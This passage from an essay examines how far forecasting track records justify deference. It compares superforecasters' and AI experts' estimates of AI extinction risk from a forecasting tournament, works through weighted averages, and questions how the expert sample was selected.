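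A reader can put a number on how much deference a record justifies. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that superforecasters are more accurate than experts on questions about the next three years, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that this advantage extends to 2100. If it doesn't, either group is equally likely to be closer to the truth:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58 percent

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. Giving the superforecasters 90 percent of the weight produces an average of 0.6 percent. Giving them 58 percent produces 1.5 percent, close to the 1.7 percent from equal weights. Unless skill at short-run forecasting carries over strongly to long-run questions, knowing which group has the better record barely changes the answer. The tournament also gives little reason to start with a 90 percent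 weight, since the two groups tied overall and the experts did better on AI.

The sample of experts also has problems. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Anyone who defers to these experts is therefore relying partly on a group selected for its willingness to spend months debating existential risk.

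A track record is more useful for ruling forecasters out than for ranking the rest. In the tournament, the public scored so much worse than everyone else that 38 questions were enough to show it, but the differences among serious forecasters were too small to detect. Combining the serious forecasters' answers improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups would have. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger adds that policymakers find it hard to act on a number from strangers without an explanation, and that the early tournaments didn't measure the quality of explanations. For AI this may be the bigger gap, because readers can learn from an explanation which mechanism a forecast depends on, and Kokotajlo's and Brooks's successes show that a forecaster can get the date right but the mechanism wrong.

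Deferring to the forecasters with the best records also doesn't settle which forecast to adopt. Another reader of the tournament's results noticed that Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all performed strongly in public contests, and all put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. Three examples chosen after the fact prove little, as that reader admitted, but they show that it is a mistake to cite "the best forecasters" as though they agreed.
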